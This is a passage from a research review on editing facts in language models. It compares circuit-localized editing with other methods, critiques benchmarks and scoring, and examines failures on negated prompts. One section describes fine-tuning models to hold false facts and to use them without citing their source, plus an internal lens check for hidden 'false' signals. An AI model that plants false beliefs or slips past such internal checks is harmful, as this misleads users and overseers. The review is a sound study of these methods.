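The researchers tested it on MQuAKE, a set of 3,000 cases with questions that take two to four steps. CaKE, the strongest earlier method in most comparisons, fine-tunes a model on practice questions that require it to reason with the new fact. The table shows the percentage of multi-step questions answered correctly.

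| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA without localization | 24.1 | 25.6 | 9.8 | 31.2 |
| ROME | 15.0 | 12.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 |
| CaKE | 35.0 | 40.5 | 56.3 | 35.4 |
| MCircKE | 50.4 | 49.0 | 59.3 | 46.2 |

MCircKE led in every model, but by only 3 points in GPT-J. In GPT-2 Large, its accuracy on direct questions about the edited fact was 64.9 percent, below CaKE's 71.7 percent.

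A further test on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large checked whether the choice of circuit mattered. Accuracy on multi-step questions was 67.7 percent when training the chosen circuit, 39.3 percent when training the entire model, 26.0 percent when training only the MLPs, and 15.1 percent when training the same number of random connections. This is strong evidence that the circuit search found useful places to train. The poor result for MLPs suggests that changing how a model looks up a fact doesn't guarantee that later steps can use it.

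Zhao and colleagues measured whether models could use new facts. They did not measure whether anyone could recover the old ones, as the relearning test does. They tested only single edits, so it is unclear whether many edits would interfere with one another. Because the search begins with a multi-step prompt, an editor also has to decide in advance which consequences of the fact to trace.

The circuit does not have to be specific to each fact, either. Across 200 cases, the circuits overlapped much more than random sets of components did. The researchers suggest reusing circuits to save computation, which would make the method more like choosing one set of sites for many facts.

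### Whether the model can use the new fact

MQuAKE can make edits look more useful than they are, because many of its questions have the edited object as their final answer. After the Space Needle edit, "Which city has the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair?" requires two steps, but the answer is still "London", the word the edit inserted. Asking which river runs through that city would require the model to use "London" as an intermediate step.

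Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, separated two-step questions whose answer is the newly written object from those that use the object as an intermediate step. The first kind made up 241 of 300 test cases for Qwen 2.5 7B, and plain fine-tuning answered 81 to 89 percent of such cases correctly. On 213 questions of the second kind, it was right only 30 percent of the time in Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. CaKE scored between 27 and 34 percent on these, so its practice questions gave no clear benefit.

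Shi did not test MCircKE, and MCircKE's published scores do not separate the two kinds of question. Zhao and colleagues do report that after edits to the first step, the median rank of the new intermediate answer rose from 1,072nd to 34th among the tokens decoded at GPT-2 Large's final layer. This suggests that the edits reached the intermediate step, but it doesn't show how often the second step succeeded.

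AlphaEdit, which writes facts into early MLP layers, scored 46 to 53 percent on the stepping-stone questions, higher than CaKE. That supports editing the lookup stage. But AlphaEdit scored 2 to 12 percent when a question reached the edited subject only through an earlier step. *ACE* (2025) tries to fix this by editing both the deeper layers that hold a fact's value and the shallower layers that activate it.

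Shi's own method trains LoRA updates throughout the model. It adds a training objective that makes the vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" resemble the vector the original model produces when it reads the new country's name. This raised accuracy on stepping-stone questions to between 62 and 71 percent, higher than the unedited models achieved with their original facts.

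Choosing the right layer for this comparison helped. In Qwen 2.5, accuracy was 57 to 59 percent when the vectors had to match at layer 10, and 62 to 71 percent at layer 24, where the second step finishes reading the stepping stone. But the choice of target mattered more. With the country's input or output embedding as the target at the same late layer, accuracy was only 22 to 27 percent across the three models. Knowing where to write is of limited use if the next step cannot read what is written there.

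### Whether a circuit remains a good guide

A circuit search examines the model before the edit, but training can change which components perform a task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning in *Navigating by Old Maps*, and found that connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLPs.

They then compared training 800 components from the original circuit with training 800 random ones. On arithmetic in Mistral, both did better than training the entire model, but the circuit components did not do substantially better than the random ones. Freezing most of the model seems to have helped, whichever components the researchers left trainable.

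Training the circuit was slightly more effective at removing knowledge about hazardous biology. The model got 73.6 percent of the targeted questions wrong afterward, compared with 71.6 percent after training random components and 68.5 percent after training the entire model. On questions it was supposed to keep answering, its accuracy was 45.7, 44.1 and 46.7 percent, in the same order. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to the greater stability of the MLP connections that dominate knowledge tasks.

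*CLUE* (2025) found that localized unlearning preserved other abilities better than fine-tuning without localization. Some of that benefit could come from training fewer weights, wherever they are. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes a controlled study in which changing randomly selected regions worked equally well.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026) still found that location matters in models that process images as well as text. It combined causal tracing with weight-transplant tests to distinguish components involved in an answer from those that store editable information. When the training data contained only material to forget, the MLP layers it identified were important for selectively removing a person's identity.

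Chen and colleagues also used the circuit from a model after ordinary fine-tuning to choose which components of the original model to train. On arithmetic, this worked better than using the original model's circuit. The best components to update may therefore be those that will perform the task afterward, which might not be the ones that stored the old information.

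## Whether testing can replace knowing the location

If the storage site is often a poor guide to where an edit should go, a developer could stop looking for the site and trust any edit that passes enough varied tests, wherever it is in the network. But edits with nearly perfect scores have repeatedly failed when researchers asked the edited models new kinds of questions.

### Testing what follows from an edit

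CounterFact's paraphrases and neighborhood prompts do not test the consequences of a new fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits to test them. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

| What the question tests | Wanted after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The new sibling also has Prince as a sibling |
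| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include the new sibling's |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has the new sibling |
| Other names for the subject | Prince's full name gives the same answer |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still a sibling |
| Other relations | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

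Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models of up to 20 billion parameters. They kept only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model could answer before the edit, yet average accuracy on those questions was only 38 to 66 percent. After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen facts but 5.5 percent for facts about popular subjects, which have more related facts to update.

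The researchers also examined 200 wrong answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in 20.5 percent of them, declined to answer in 45 percent, and gave another wrong or unrelated answer in the rest. The old answer would have been correct for some questions, since not every fact should change. Even so, the return of a suppressed fact seems to explain only part of the failure.

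*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the multi-step questions that Zhao and colleagues later used to test circuit editing. In one case, two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. Asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, the model should then answer Beijing instead of Emeryville. GPT-J answered 40.5 percent of the multi-step questions correctly before editing. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3 percent of the new facts but answered only 7.4 percent of the multi-step questions correctly, even though a correct answer to any of three wordings counted. With MEMIT, the figures were 96.2 and 7.0 percent. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised the multi-step score after ROME edits to 19.9 percent.

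Tests can be wrong too. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that in the 3,000-case version of MQuAKE, edits from one case could change the right answer in another. Making all the edits together made 998 of the expected answers wrong. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set later that year. A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong intermediate step, so *PokeMQA* (2023) counts a question as solved only if every step is correct. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) also scores the edited step, the unedited step and the full question separately, which helps show where the reasoning fails.

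### Letting the model write its own answer

Many editing studies score edits with teacher forcing. If the target answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test supplies "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next token, even if the model would have written something else. The test also stops at the length of the target answer, so it doesn't measure anything the model would have added.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this method with ordinary question answering, in which the model writes freely. They used 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. After editing, Llama 2 7B answered 38.5 percent correctly across six editing methods, whereas the usual evaluation gives about 96 percent.

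To find the cause, they changed how they scored 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one step at a time. Each row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

| Change to the test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the usual method) | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 96.7% | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| A language model judges the answer | 95.4% | 88.6% | 100.0% |
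| The model decides when to stop | 47.8% | 46.1% | 20.2% |
| Instructions come before the question | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Most of the fall came from letting the model generate text until it stopped on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, drifted to another subject or contradicted it. One gave "April 1st" as the end of April Fools' Day, then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". An answer that repeats "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times still contains the new fact, so the lower scores understate how often the edit installed it, but they are a better measure of whether the edited model is usable.

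### Measuring what an edit leaves alone

Tests of whether an edit leaves unrelated knowledge intact can miss large changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, attribute this to comparing the edited model's answers with the dataset's instead of with the model's answers before the edit. They asked an unedited Llama 3 8B model 2,000 unrelated questions from the zsRE dataset, and only about 33 percent of its answers matched the dataset's. Most of the questions therefore test whether an edit preserved knowledge that the model never had.

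Teacher forcing hides this mismatch. Once the test supplies "Massachusetts", a model can predict "Institute of Technology" even if it does not encode where the person in the question works. Llama 3 still predicted 37.6 percent of the answer tokens correctly on the questions it got wrong, close to the 40.6 percent on the questions it got right.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit. They take the k most probable next tokens each time and calculate

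overlap = (number of tokens in both lists) / k

If seven of the ten most probable tokens are the same, the overlap is 0.7. To compare this measure with the usual ones, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 while varying the weight that MEMIT gives to old keys from 1.5 million down to 150. The normal weight is 15,000. On CounterFact, neighborhood success fell only from 89.7 to 87.1 percent, while the share of prompts with the same most probable next token fell from 95.4 to 74.1 percent. On zsRE, that share fell from 82.6 to 29.4 percent, while the usual score rose slightly.

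The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between methods. AlphaEdit scored slightly better than MEMIT on zsRE's unrelated questions by the usual measure (45.3 against 43.3 percent). But it left the most probable token unchanged for only 32.6 percent of them, compared with 46.0 percent for MEMIT.

The new measure uses only the first token of an answer, and it counts as damage even a harmless change, such as beginning with "The" instead of "It". An edit that does nothing gets a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside a test of whether the model gives the new fact.

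### Edited models and the word "not"

The usual scores also lack prompts about the edited subject for which the new object would be a wrong answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* adds such prompts by using negation. In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model that had learned this should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

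The study made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100, with nine locate-then-edit methods. After MEMIT edits to Qwen 2.5 7B, the new object was more probable than the old one for 98.0 percent of ordinary CounterFact prompts and 95.7 percent of negated ones. This score is loose, because "English" can be more probable than "French" without being what the model would write. The table gives MEMIT's results by a stricter score, the percentage of prompts for which the model's output exactly matched the new object.

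| Dataset | Qwen 2.5 7B, "is" | Qwen 2.5 7B, "is not" | Llama 3 8B, "is" | Llama 3 8B, "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 98.2 | 69.4 |
| zsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 95.5 | 87.0 |
| MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 96.7 | 60.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 77.5 | 6.2 |

The other methods gave broadly similar results. In a further test, the edited models judged whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. The test excluded statements that a model had already called true before editing. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen called only 37.3 percent of the remaining statements true, and Llama 64.6 percent.

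The failures with "not" may not be due to editing, because unedited models also handle negation badly. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the question correctly without the "not", it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37 to 71 percent of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 56.7 percent of one set of factual questions and 86.5 percent of another, taken from RippleEdits. Even Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer about 40 percent of the time.

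In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used incomplete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which are closer to CounterFact's prompts. They compared the scores a model gave to one right and one wrong answer. Llama 3.1 scored the right answer higher for 95.2 percent of sentences without a negation but only 50.5 percent of those with one, which is no better than guessing. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 93.5 and 57.6 percent.

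The edited models' failure rates on CounterFact are thus in about the same range as those of unedited models. Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. Since an edit makes the new object very probable, it could increase repetition even if the model treated the new fact like any other. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* has no results for negated prompts before editing, so it does not show that editing caused the problem. A fair comparison would use the same prompts to negate facts that the same model had learned in training. Editing doesn't appear to fix the problem either. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), using AlphaEdit to install negated statements changed the models' behavior but did not resolve their general trouble with negation.

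### Whether precise localization encourages shortcuts

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* reports a second result that reveals more about the editing methods. When the edit itself was negative, such as one stating that Darrieux's mother tongue "is not English", the model often gave the negated answer, "English", to the ordinary prompt. With MEMIT on CounterFact, this happened for 81.5 percent of facts in Llama 3 and 74.4 percent in Qwen. The models' poor handling of negation may again be partly responsible. But the method also rewards "English" after the negative prompt and never penalizes it after the ordinary one, so it doesn't train the model to answer the two prompts differently.

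The paper attributes the problem to the search for a precise location. It compares editing with adversarial attacks, in which a change too small for a person to notice makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. An editor similarly looks for the position where a small change most affects the output. The edit teaches the model when to produce "English" but not when to avoid it, so a shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English" is enough. If this is right, editing at the most influential site makes a change less complete, whereas the argument for known sites assumes the opposite.

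A defender of localization can reply that the fault lies in the methods' training objective rather than in where they make the change. An editor could keep the same site and add negated prompts and true-or-false questions to the objective. Unedited models also retrieve facts at the subject, before they reach the word "not", and handle the negation in later layers, so writing a fact at the subject is not in itself a shortcut. Experiments by Guo and colleagues support this reply, since edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions better than edits elsewhere with the same objective.

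*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* cannot separate the effect of a narrow site from that of a narrow objective, because all nine methods it tests combine the two. To separate them, researchers would have to use the same objective with and without localization and compare the results on negated prompts.

### Updating a model without locating the fact

Some editing methods do not require locating the fact. Yang and colleagues compared several of them with ROME and MEMIT on Llama 2 7B, testing single edits separately and then 1,000 edits made one after another.

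| Method | How it updates the model | Success, single edit | Success after 1,000 edits | Unrelated knowledge kept after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tuning | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| MEND | Hypernetwork | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | External memory | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% |
| WISE | External memory | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| ROME, repaired version | Locate-then-edit | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
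| MEMIT | Locate-then-edit | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

For a single edit, fine-tuning was only slightly better than the locate-then-edit methods. It was far better after 1,000 edits, but by then it had destroyed most of the model's unrelated knowledge. GRACE preserved that knowledge but installed almost none of the new answers. Across the three models tested, fine-tuning averaged 40.5 percent after 1,000 edits, while the other methods averaged about 3 percent. FT-M still involves some choice of location, because it normally trains a single layer, though that layer is the same for every fact.

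Fine-tuning on a large set of varied documents works better than fine-tuning on isolated answers. Slocum and colleagues compared fine-tuning on documents with AlphaEdit and with instructions in the prompt, using 24 false claims and Llama 3.3 70B. They had Claude write 20 versions of the prompt and used the most effective one for each claim. The prompted model applied the claims in coding tasks and rough estimates about as consistently as the fine-tuned model, but it often abandoned them when another model argued against them. AlphaEdit usually installed one aspect of a claim without the rest. It may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had to break detailed stories into single-sentence facts to fit its format.

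The fine-tuned model was less consistent about the most absurd claims. After training on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when prompted to criticize a text that stated it. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each claim needed its own set of documents and its own training run.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid a separate fine-tuning run for each fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, placing the relevant fact in a tag before each document, so that the model would treat any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the fine-tuned model used the fact without citing the prompt in 86 percent of answers, compared with 9 percent for the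 original model. It still abandoned the facts under pressure more easily than models fine-tuned on one fact each.

Stating the new fact in the prompt can also work better than editing the weights. When Cohen and colleagues put "Imagine that" and the new fact before each question, LLaMA's average score on RippleEdits was 29 points higher than after ROME edits. Ren and colleagues' results with a text store also support this. These methods make the storage site largely irrelevant for keeping a model's answers current, but not for removing a secret.

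### What tests and internal analysis can each establish

The case against relying on tests is that nobody can list every question an edited model might face. RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edit, and Cohen and colleagues say it covers only a small fraction of possible consequences. It does not check, for instance, whether moving the capital of France changes the population of Poland. Methods that seemed nearly perfect on paraphrases failed on multi-step questions, and then on free writing, so there is little reason to assume current tests have found every kind of failure. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* offers its own tests only as a starting point, because an edit could pass them and still rely on a shortcut.

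A test also becomes less informative once developers train models to pass it. Sutradhar and Roger added a round of training that rewarded their model for using the fact in the tag without mentioning the tag. Its scores improved, but the reward was almost the same as their main measure of success, and they warn that this makes the scores harder to trust.

They therefore added a check that they had not trained the model to pass. It uses a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model was answering. These words were prominent when the original model was given a false fact, but after training they were about as weak for false facts as for true ones. The check examines the model's internal workings without identifying which weights store anything.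 So the limits of output tests are a reason to look inside a model, but not necessarily to find where a fact is stored.

Internal analysis can also explain why a model fails, which output tests alone may not reveal. Zhou and colleagues found that adding "not" shifted Llama 3.1's preferences in the right direction for 97.4 percent of their sentence pairs, though often not far enough to change the answer. When they blocked attention in the later layers from bringing in information from most of the prompt, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent. The model processes negation, but later attention layers often override the result. Someone who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the model ignores the word "not".

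Yet researchers judge an internal explanation by testing it. Zhou and colleagues' account is convincing largely because their intervention improved the model's answers. The lens readings are informative because they are high for facts that the original model rejects. Even careful internal studies can disagree. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models handle negation by suppressing the original answer and promoting a favorite alternative. Zhou and colleagues find that models rely more on building a representation of the negated idea, such as "not gas", than on suppression. Both groups studied Llama 3.1 8B and supported their accounts with interventions, although they used different prompts.

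A claim about where a model stores a fact also needs testing. For example, the claim that layer 5 holds "Ankara" can be checked by changing layer 5 and seeing whether "Ankara" returns in another question format or after retraining. If it does, the claim was wrong or incomplete, however good the evidence from tracing. If it doesn't, the tests provide much of the reason for trusting the edit.

Knowing how a model retrieves a fact can still help testers choose questions. A developer who knew that models use deeper layers for the later steps of a multi-step question would know to test such questions after editing only the early layers. In practice, Zhong and colleagues discovered the failure on multi-step questions through testing in 2023, and researchers traced it to the deeper layers a year later.
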